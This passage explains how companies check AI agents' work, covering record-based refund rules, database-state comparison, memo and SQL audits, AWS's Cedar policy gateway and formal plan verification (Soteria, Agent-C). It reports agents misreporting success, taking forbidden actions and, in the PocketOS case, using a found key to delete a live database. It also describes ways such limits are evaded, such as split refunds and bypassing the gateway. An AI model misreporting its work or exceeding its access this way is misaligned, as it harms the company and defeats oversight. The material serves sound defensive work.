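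Another option is to add a different kind of evidence instead of another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the effective number of votes can understate the value of such a check, because it averages over all items and the check may matter only where the vote is close. If three models would refuse a claim and two would pay it, a sixth opinion based on the same file adds little. The carrier's record of when the second parcel arrived could settle the matter, and could also overturn a unanimous refusal.

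## Checking investment memos and database queries against records

The carrier's delivery record can overturn a unanimous refusal because it doesn't depend on how a model read the claim. Programs can make many such checks on an agent's finished work. They compare the output with rules and records, so it doesn't matter how many steps the agent took or how many models agreed with it.

The simplest checks test the format, for example whether a refund contains an order number, an amount and a currency. Others test the arithmetic, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total, or whether the refunds in the shop's ledger match the payments on its bank statement, which accountants call reconciliation. A program can also recompute a result from the source records, for example by calculating the last day of a return period from the delivery date. The most demanding check, used in τ-bench,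 compares the final database with its required state.

### Four checks for a refund

For claims like the one about the kettle, a programmer might write four rules that every payment must satisfy:

| Rule | Record used | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists and belongs to this customer | Order database | The agent miscopied the order number |
| The refund is no more than the price paid | Payment record | The agent paid 800 euros instead of 80 |
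| The claim arrived within the return period | Delivery record | The agent accepted a claim a month late |
| The order has no earlier refund | Refund ledger | The agent paid again after a timeout |

These rules need only a few lines of code, cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time. (A company can also apply them before the money leaves, which later sections cover.)

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle also bought a toaster for 95 euros last week. The agent picks the wrong order and refunds the toaster. That order exists and is hers, the refund equals the price paid, the return period is still open and there is no earlier refund. The payment passes all four checks, although she has received 15 euros too much. The records also now show a refund for the wrong item, so she could still claim for the kettle, and if the toaster breaks next week, the check for earlier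 refunds will block a justified refund.

A fifth rule could require the order number in the refund to match the one in the claim. This works if customers enter the number on a form. If a customer only writes that her kettle is broken, a model has to identify the order from her message, and it may make the same error as the agent.

The four rules also don't cover refusals, because no money moves. Suppose the department's 100 systematic errors are all wrongly refused two-parcel orders. The programmer could find all 100 in the first month by adding a rule that recomputes the deadline from the last delivery whenever the agent gives an expired return period as its reason, but would first have to anticipate this kind of error.

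### Comparing the database with its required state

Comparing the whole database with its required state would catch the toaster refund without a special rule. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) use this method in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to check 507 business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims. The agent can complete a task in any way, but it passes only if it meets every condition. In a typical refund task, the right order must have the right status, the refund must exist, and no unrelated customer or item may have changed. The last condition catches mistakes nobody listed in advance. Across 14 models, about 10% of the failed runs ended with a change that went through but was wrong, and the agent sometimes reported success anyway.

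Someone has to specify the required state for each task. Test designers can do this, but a live refund department would first have to decide every claim itself. Companies therefore often ask a model to read the conversation and judge the result.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from a successor to τ-bench. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of the conversations. Two people then labelled a sample of 120. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, but the database comparison caught them. A stronger judge still passed six. When it also received the policy, it caught all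 11 but rejected most of the correct conversations.

Im also tried a minimal rule, which flags a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or left it unchanged when the task called for one. This rule also caught all 11 cases, but it was bound to, because Im counted only cases in which the agent made a change that the task did not call for. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the human labellers thought the agent had wrongly decided whether to make a change. The database comparison caught 40 of these and the minimal rule caught 24. Different versions of the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught between 6 and 9, even though they read the whole conversation and the minimal rule uses only one yes-or-no fact about each request.

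Comparing final states also misses some failures. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. Real customers would have received no answer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three retail runs that made two changes to an order in a forbidden sequence and still got full marks because the final data was right. Im cites an airline study in which 8 to 17% of database changes broke the policy even though the final state was correct. A company that cares about the sequence of steps needs separate rules for it.

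### Investment memos by four agents

A report can contain dozens of facts to check, compared with only a few in a refund. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos of about 1,000 words each, covering 30 large companies over 12 quarters, with one memo per agent for each company and quarter. For each memo, the agent received the company's official documents for that quarter, such as its stock-market filing and earnings release, and was told to use nothing else.

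A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and chose a check for each one. It looked up reported figures, recalculated growth rates and searched the documents for statements about causes. One memo reported that Apple's sales had risen 7.9%, from $94.9 billion to $102.5 billion. Those rounded figures give 8.0%, so the check needs the unrounded figures or a small tolerance to avoid rejecting correct claims.

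Before comparing two figures, the program checked whether they referred to the same company, period, unit and accounting definition. It counted a claim as refuted only if matching evidence directly contradicted it. If it found no usable evidence, it labelled the claim unverified and did not count it as an error.

| Agent | Claims | Refuted claims | Memos with a refuted claim | Refuted claims per affected memo |
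|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 22,757 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 17,920 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17,416 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 19,179 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Fewer than two claims in a hundred were refuted, yet about four memos in ten contained at least one refuted claim. Small error rates add up over the claims in a memo, as they do over the steps of a long task. If errors were independent, a Codex memo with 63 claims would have a 68% chance of containing at least one ($1-0.9823^{63}$), almost twice the observed rate. Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos, and 25 of its 360 memos had six or more errors. For the other three agents, the same calculation gives 43% to 47%, which is closer to the observed rates.

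The refuted claims were of three types. The study does not report how many claims of each type the agents made, so the rates below are per 1,000 claims of all types:

| Agent | Wrong figure | Wrong growth calculation | Figure wrongly described as not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.8 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Code | 10.0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 10.3 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Qwen | 8.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

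All four agents got figures wrong at nearly the same rate. Codex had more refuted claims overall because it often wrote that a company had not disclosed a figure when the documents contained it. Without those claims, about 1.2% of its claims would be refuted, similar to the other agents.

To find out how often the program raised false alarms, people reviewed 200 of its refutations, 50 for each agent, and confirmed 188 (94%). Most of the other 12 involved a mismatch in the reporting period or the definition of a figure, or evidence too weak to contradict the claim. If 6% of all 1,063 refutations were wrong, about 64 would be false alarms. Because people reviewed only refuted claims, the results don't measure how many wrong claims the program missed.

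### Errors that no rule covered

The program refuted few claims, but this does not mean that the rest were right, because it fully verified only 44% of all claims. It partially verified another 35%, could not verify 7%, and set aside 12% as opinions, disclaimers and the like.

A Codex memo on Home Depot contains two errors among the partially verified claims. It gives the company's quarterly sales as $39.7 billion and, in the same section, sales of building materials as $52.8 billion. One product group can't have outsold the whole company, so the second figure evidently covers the full year. The memo also reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, and in the next sentence that none of the listed items declined. The program had no rules requiring parts to fit the total or consecutive sentences to agree. A programmer could add both rules now that the errors are known.

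An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found other problems. Some memos presented events from after the reporting period as established fact. The program tended to label these claims unverified, because nothing in the documents contradicted them, even when the memo's whole outlook depended on them. Other memos mixed up adjacent rows in a forecast table, or treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing.

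The program is still useful for helping people choose which claims to review. An analyst who reviewed only the refuted and unverified claims would read about 9% of the total but would miss the errors in the Home Depot memo. Adding the partially verified claims would raise the share to 44%.

### Database queries with a promised error rate

Luo and colleagues checked the memos against companies' official documents. In many tests, however, a person wrote the reference specially for the test and may have made a mistake.

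Text-to-SQL systems turn a question such as "How many kettles did customers return in May?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Testers usually grade the system's query by running it and a human-written reference query on the same database and comparing the results.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied how this marking affects a promised error rate. For each of 508 questions, a model wrote 50 queries, and the system used the result that most of them produced, or gave no answer if too few agreed. The researchers set the required level of agreement by conformal calibration, the method described earlier for turning labelled cases into a guarantee. On average, the system was supposed to answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly, with unanswered questions not counted as errors.

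They then measured the actual error rate in three ways. The usual test checks whether each query returns the same results as the reference query on the single database that the benchmark provides for each subject, but two queries with different meanings may return the same rows by coincidence. A stricter test requires the results to match on all of dozens of databases with different contents. Finally, two SQL experts judged whether each query answered the question, without seeing the reference query or the other verdicts.

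| How the answers were marked | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference query, one database | 9.89% | 9.84% |
| Reference query, many databases | 12.96% | 20.25% |
| Two experts | 19.99% | 17.21% |

The system appears to stay within its promised error rate in the first row because the researchers used the same kind of marking to set the threshold. The experts found wrong answers almost twice as often as promised. The stricter test did not solve the problem, since it understated the experts' error rate for one model and overstated it for the other. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but only about 37% of those it rejected.

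Liu and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and it covers one batch of queries from each of two models. But with every method the researchers tried for handling doubtful verdicts, the experts' error rate was at least 6 percentage points higher than the rate in the first row.

### An audit of the reference queries

Faulty reference queries were part of the reason. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and returns nothing, so the test rejects a model that finds the number. Another asks which car uses the least petrol. The database stores fuel economy as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën, while the model converts them to numbers and returns a Mazda.

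An AI model had flagged 73 of the 508 questions as probably having a faulty reference. To test these flags, the researchers arranged an audit with two database engineers and preregistered the rule for interpreting the result before anyone judged a query. The flags would count as supported if at least 40% of the flagged references were faulty and this share was at least 25 percentage points higher than in a comparison group.

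The engineers received 153 reference queries in random order, without seeing which ones the AI had flagged or how the tested models had answered. They had to read and run each query. The comparison group was a sample of questions on which the strict test had rejected at least one answer but the AI had not flagged the reference query. Another sample came from questions on which the test had rejected no answers.

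| Group | References audited | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 73 | 40 (54.8%) |
| Some answer rejected, reference not flagged | 40 | 8 (20.0%) |
| No answer rejected | 40 | 3 (7.5%) |

The 34.8-point difference met the preregistered condition. But the engineers did not confirm 33 of the 73 flags, so a company shouldn't let a model discard references without human review.

The two samples stand for 130 and 305 questions, so the estimated share of faulty references in the whole set is

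$$\frac{40 + 0.200 \times 130 + 0.075 \times 305}{508} = 17.5\%,$$

with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. The researchers added this estimate after the audit.

The engineers worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis, and their instructions included examples of the kinds of fault the AI had reported. All of this could have made them more likely to find faults. But they agreed on whether a reference was faulty in 94% of cases, and either engineer's verdicts alone would have met the condition.

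A faulty reference can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct when the model makes the same mistake. One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. The reference query lists the first names of cat owners and dog owners separately and keeps the names on both lists, so it would wrongly include "Anna" if one Anna had only a cat and another had only a dog.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used benchmark and 62.8% of those they could check in another. They also count ambiguous questions as errors, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 17.5%. When they corrected a sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from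 seventh place to first. A company choosing from the original ranking could easily have overlooked that system.

### Policies with more than one reading

Sometimes the reference is wrong only because it accepts just one of several reasonable answers. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports this problem in seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench's successor. For instance, the policy provides for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents usually concluded that a customer who had neither changed nor cancelled should get nothing, but the reference answer was to pay. On the two tasks that depended on this clause, three models succeeded in only one of 24 runs.

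The benchmark's next version changed all seven tasks but not the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same unclear clause, and the new version resolved them in opposite ways by rewriting the simulated customers' instructions. Cao recommends instead adding one sentence to the policy to clarify the clause, which would also settle future cases.

The shop's equivalent of this clause is the return period for orders delivered in two parcels. If the programmer also believes that the period starts with the first delivery, the new rule for refusals will confirm all 100 wrong decisions each month. If somebody then corrects the agent, the third payment rule will flag 100 justified refunds as errors. Before using past decisions or coded rules as a reference, the department should have two experienced employees independently decide a sample of claims that includes two-parcel orders, and investigate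 every case where they disagree with each other or with the reference.

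## Amazon's rule check on each agent action

Rules like the four in the previous section can also run before the money is sent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS released it to all customers on March 3, 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the company treats the model as untrusted because it can make mistakes and an attacker can manipulate it with instructions hidden in a message or document. AWS therefore checks each action the model requests before other software carries it out. Rules in the model's instructions are a weaker defence because the model may not follow them. Checks inside each tool are more dependable, but AWS argues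 that they are hard to audit when scattered across many tools.

### One refund call

Suppose the agent decides to refund the broken kettle. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a similar call through the service:

1. The agent calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, here 80 euros.
2. The call goes to a gateway, which is separate software between the agent and its tools. It runs outside the agent's code.
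3. The gateway builds a request from the call and from a signed login token. The token identifies the user and the user's role, while the call supplies the tool's name and its arguments (the order number and the amount).
4. The policy engine, which stores the company's rules, evaluates the request against them.
5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway passes the call on and the tool pays. If it is "deny", the tool never receives the call and the agent gets an error message.

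The role comes from the token, which the model can't alter. The model fills in the order number and the amount, so a rule can cap the amount but can't verify that it matches what the customer paid.

The gateway blocks every call that no rule expressly permits. If a company connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool, which is usually safer than letting the agent use it without a rule. When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny.

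A company can first run the gateway in a mode that logs decisions without blocking anything, so that employees can see which refunds the rules would have blocked. Somebody then has to remember to switch enforcement on.

### A refund policy in Cedar

Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for permissions. The following policy, adapted from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, limits refunds by role and amount:

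```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<address of the gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The part in round brackets defines which calls the rule covers. The principal is the logged-in user, the action is the refund tool, and the resource is the gateway. The `when` part adds three conditions, and `&&` means all must hold. The token must contain a role, the role must be "refund-agent", and the amount in the call must be below 200. With this policy alone, the gateway allows the 80-euro refund for the kettle and denies one for 800 euros or for exactly 200.

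Cedar's `<` operator doesn't work on decimals. A shop that refunds amounts such as 79.95 euros can express them in cents or use a separate comparison for decimals.

A rule can also start with `forbid`, which overrides any number of permits. AWS gives the example of an emergency rule that forbids all refunds. If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the permit rules, $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are the forbid rules, and each is either true or false for a request *q*, the decision is

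$$\text{allow}(q) = \bigl(P_1(q) \lor \dots \lor P_m(q)\bigr) \land \lnot\bigl(F_1(q) \lor \dots \lor F_n(q)\bigr).$$

The gateway allows an action only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule matches. If there are no permit rules, the first condition can't be met, so the gateway denies every action.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these policies can refer only to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the arguments of the call. They can't look up an order, so the refund tool itself has to make the four refund checks from the previous section, which all need a company record. One of AWS's example policies denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model fills in that date as an argument of the call.

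### What automated reasoning proves

Cedar's analysis tools cover every possible request, whereas a tester who sends the gateway a few hundred sample refunds could miss one that the rules handle wrongly. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tools translate the rules into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. To check whether a permit rule can ever apply, the solver searches for a request that meets all its conditions. If none exists, the solver proves it, which shows the rule's author that the rule is useless.

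AWS gives examples of three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule never applies | It permits refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | No request can meet the condition (the author meant "or") |
| A rule always applies | It permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100 | Every request for the discount passes |
| Two rules conflict | One permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers | The permit has no effect |

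The solver can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. In another example, a policy gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items but excludes limited editions. Somebody then changes the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old version denied, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

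If the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every possible request, and if it reports a violation, at least one request violates the property. AWS has proved that the translation into formulas is correct.

However, the standard checks find only logical defects. Suppose an employee types 2000 instead of 200 as the refund limit. The rule still applies in some cases but not all, and it conflicts with no other rule, so it passes. A comparison with the previous version would show that the new rule permits more, but a person would still have to notice that the change was a mistake.

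By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if its analysis finds a problem, but AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes a setting that ignores the findings. Ignoring them can be dangerous for forbid rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) explains that the engine skips any rule that causes an error. If a forbid rule misspells "amount", the engine may skip it, and a permit rule can then let through a payment it was meant to block.

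The default setting could also block an emergency rule that forbids all refunds. Such a rule leaves every refund permit without effect, which is one of the conflicts the analysis checks for. A company should find out before an emergency whether AWS will accept the rule.

### From plain English to Cedar

Employees who don't know Cedar can describe a rule in English. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of allowing a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. A language model drafts the Cedar policy, and software checks that the draft refers only to tools and arguments that exist. The solver then looks for conditions that are impossible or always true. If either check fails, the errors are used to correct the draft. AWS states that this process significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

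None of these checks can confirm that the draft means what its author intended. AWS's guide warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against "A or B and C", which can be read in two ways. Either reading can produce a valid policy. The service shows which part of the English text each draft came from, so the author can compare the two.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such translations are right. GPT-6-Luna translated 200 sets of English requirements into Cedar policies. A translation counted as right only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy.

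The model's direct translations were right in 132 cases (66%), while the researchers' own method, AutoCedar, was right in 178 (89%). In AutoCedar, a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves a formal version of each requirement before the model writes the policy. The software then checks the policy against the approved versions. Another 19 policies passed every check but were still wrong because the approved versions contained errors. In 17 of these cases, the checks required the policy to allow something that the reference denied.

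The 66% does not measure AWS's service, which checks and corrects its drafts. But Vatsa and colleagues point out that AWS checks for general defects, not against an approved version of each requirement, so it could miss the same kind of error. Their example is a musician who lets her band download an album. A policy that checks only whether somebody has the role "band member" would also let members of every other band download it. A refund policy could similarly let a store manager approve refunds for all stores when the company meant only the manager's own.

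Company rules may also be harder to translate than the 200 test cases, because a model wrote the English for those cases from precise specifications. In a second test, the researchers used requirements documents from three collections and 316 requests based on them. The direct translations could represent 253 of the requests and decided 109 of those correctly, compared with 268 of 270 for AutoCedar. The model's task was harder in this test because it also had to define the types of user and action, which AWS takes from the login system and the tools.

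Translated rules can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records, and added constraints from existing software. When they applied the resulting Cedar rules to recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

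Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the rules cover the policy well. Many of the agents probably did break a rule, such as the one that requires confirmation before a change, and they couldn't go back and ask for it because their actions were already recorded. But the study didn't measure how much legitimate work the rules would prevent. The researchers warn that developers switch protections off entirely if the protections make an agent much less useful. A company could run a trial in logging mode to see whether its own rules would block legitimate work.

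### What the guarantee covers

The same Cedar rules always give the same decision on the same request, whatever the model does. The request here means all the information the rules use, including the user's identity, the tool and the arguments.

Disselkoen and colleagues proved the main properties behind this guarantee for a mathematical model of Cedar's engine. A matching forbid rule always overrides any permit, no request is allowed without a matching permit, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and the engine always reaches a decision. Customers use a separate program, written in another programming language. The team hasn't proved that this program matches the model, but compares the two every day on millions of random inputs. These and related tests found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs found four more, all since fixed. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the engine works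 as described.

The agent's requests can still vary between runs. If it requests 80 euros for the kettle on one run and 800 on the next, the gateway will allow the first request and deny the second. If it refunds the 95-euro toaster by mistake, the gateway will allow that every time, because the amount is below the limit. The rules apply only to tool calls, so they don't help the 100 two-parcel customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, or stop the agent from promising a customer money in a message.

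The engine also evaluates each Cedar request separately from earlier ones. If the payment system times out and the agent repeats the 80-euro refund, the gateway allows it again. An agent can get around the 200-euro limit by making two 150-euro refunds. The refund tool has to catch both cases, unless the company writes rules about earlier actions using Dogwood, a second language described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

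All of this applies only to calls that go through the gateway. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that in April 2026, a coding agent at the car rental software company PocketOS found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups. Rules at a gateway can't stop an agent that has such a key and can call the provider directly.

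AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* similarly warns that a gateway for calls to the agent itself is useful only if callers can't bypass it. The sample configuration rejects every caller except the gateway's own account, and AWS adds that anyone who can act as that account can get in too. A refund department can apply this by having its payment system accept refund calls only from the gateway, and by keeping all other payment keys where the agent can't find them.

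## Proving that a booking agent's plan obeys the rules

An airline might require an agent to look up a reservation, check that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights, and check how long ago she booked before canceling it. The agent's permission to cancel therefore depends on what it did earlier.

Suppose the agent makes these checks on one run and skips them on another, but requests the cancellation of reservation RES123 both times. The two requests are identical, so Cedar rules, which depend only on the current request, must either allow both or deny both. An extra argument such as "flights checked: yes" wouldn't help, because the model could write it without having checked anything. To tell the two runs apart, the software needs its own record of earlier calls.

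AWS added such a record in August 2026. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the policy engine stores each session's events, and companies can write rules about them in Dogwood, which extends Cedar. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then sends money to a different account number. A Dogwood rule can block the transfer by requiring the number to match the one from the lookup. Another rule can add up an agent's spending, which would stop the agent from splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

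InfoQ (2026) describes a problem with such running totals. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, none has gone through when the engine checks the total. A rule that adds up completed transfers can let all three through, so the rule should add up requests instead. The record also covers only one session, so these rules would miss a second refund made in another session.

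AWS has continued to add products of this kind, including a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

Checking each tool call can stop a forbidden step, but it doesn't show the agent how to finish the task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The system uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program, plan or set of rules has a stated property.

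### A cancellation plan written as a program

A language model translates each company's policy document into formal rules once, and people check the rules and add missing ones. This preparation took the researchers a few hours for each of their three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for an airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for office and computer tasks.

Each tool also gets a contract, which consists of a precondition that the inputs must meet before the call and a postcondition that the tool guarantees the result will meet. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

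When a customer asks to cancel RES123, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. The paper's example uses two rules: the customer must not have taken any of the flights, and she must have booked within the last 24 hours. (The full policy has other grounds for cancelling, such as a business-class ticket.) Here is the model's plan in condensed form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)               then CHECK_AGE
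CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24 then DO_CANCEL, else NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)     then DONE
```

The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and either cancels or refuses. It ends at DONE or NOT_PERMITTED.

### What the verifier proves

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves statements about other programs. For each step *s*, Soteria works out a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything known about the plan's data at that point. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, Σ includes the postconditions of the two earlier tools and the fact that `hrs` is at most 24. Dafny then tries to prove three things.

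1. Every call is valid. If the plan calls a tool with inputs *v* under a condition *g*, then Σ(*s*) and *g* together must imply the tool's precondition *P*:

$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P(v)$$

2. The plan can't get stuck. Every step must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one of the conditions $g_1, \dots, g_n$ must hold:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$$

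3. Every possible execution obeys every policy rule.

The example plan passes the second test because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written the branches as "less than 24" and "more than 24", neither would cover a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago, and Dafny would reject the plan.

For the third test, Soteria adds a log of calls to the proof. Each entry has a step number, the inputs and the result. The rule about flights already taken then becomes

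$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists f \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; f \prec c \,\land\, f_{\text{rid}} = c_{\text{rid}} \,\land\, f_{\text{result}} = \text{true}.$$

In words, every cancellation *c* must come after a call *f* to the tool No-Flown, for the same reservation, that returned "true" (meaning that the customer has taken none of the flights).

### Working through a plan that fails

The plan has only two paths. If the customer booked more than 24 hours ago, it never calls Cancel-Resv. There is no *c* to check, so the rule holds. If she booked within 24 hours, the log contains these calls:

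| Step | Call |
|---|---|
| 0 | Get-Resv |
| 1 | Hours-Diff |
| 2 | Cancel-Resv |

The log now contains one cancellation and no call to No-Flown, so no *f* exists and the rule fails. Dafny rejects the plan, and Soteria reports the broken rule to the model.

Dafny would also reject a repaired plan that calls No-Flown after the lookup but ignores the result. The log would contain an earlier call for the same reservation, but the tool might have returned "false", and the rule has to hold for every possible result.

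In the correct repair, the plan continues to CHECK_AGE only if No-Flown returns "true", and otherwise goes to NOT_PERMITTED. The only path to a cancellation now calls No-Flown at step 1, gets "true", and calls Cancel-Resv at step 3 with the same reservation number, so all three parts of the condition hold. This argument doesn't depend on the reservation, the customer or the exact number of hours, so it covers every case.

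The model gets up to eight retries to repair a plan. Soteria provides verified plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, and the model only has to combine them. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with these building blocks, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The method accepts only plans without loops.

### Checks while the agent works

The proof covers the plan, which the model may not follow. Soteria therefore gives the model the remaining steps as guidance and checks every tool call again before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the log and checks whether the resulting log obeys the rules. If the model tries to cancel RES123 without calling No-Flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The model can then call No-Flown and retry the cancellation.

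This second check also covers plans that never passed verification, because Soteria uses the best partly verified plan if the retries run out. In a stricter mode, for high-stakes work, the agent may use only a fully verified plan and take only the steps that plan allows. The agent couldn't look up a second reservation for the customer unless the plan allowed it, even though no rule forbids the lookup.

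Some rules require a follow-up action, such as the office rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't block the writing because the reading hasn't happened yet, and when the task ends it can only report that the reading is missing. The proof, however, rejects any plan that leaves out the reading.

### Checking each call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces similar rules without a plan. It intervenes while the model is generating a tool call. Under a typical rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the customer owns the order. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the calls so far, plus the new one, could still be part of a run that obeys all the rules. If not, Agent-C discards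 the call and the model generates another.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give access to all the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a new response. The researchers proved that if the calls so far obey the rules, the sequence will still obey them after any further call Agent-C allows.

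Agent-C can also consult the company's database. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to her PayPal account although she had paid by credit card. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still attempted the PayPal refund. When Agent-C was used, it compared the payment method with the order record, and the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

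The two systems differ most when a rule requires a later step. Suppose a shop's agent must send a written confirmation after every refund. Agent-C would allow the refund, because the agent could still send the confirmation. If the agent then tried to finish without sending it, Agent-C would record an error, but the refund would already have gone through. Soteria would have required a plan that included the confirmation, although the model could still fail to follow it.

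### Completed tasks and violations

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. With Soteria, there were no violations on any task. The table compares the share of tasks each model completed with and without Soteria.

| Benchmark and model | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, no enforcement | Violations, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria |
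|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 29 | 60.0% |
| Airline: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 25 | 62.0% |
| Airline: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 28 | 70.0% |
| Airline: Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | 88.0% |
| Retail: GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 25 | 35.1% |
| Retail: Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 13 | 45.6% |
| Retail: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 16 | 56.1% |
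| Retail: Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon: GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 42 | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon: Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 32 | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 33 | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon: Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | 18.6% |

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while reviewing the results.

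The monitor also prevented more violations than the proofs did. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. With Gemini, verification reduced violations from 27 to 24, and adding the building blocks and the monitor reduced them to zero. A company with limited time should therefore probably build the monitor first, although the study didn't test Soteria's monitor without a plan.

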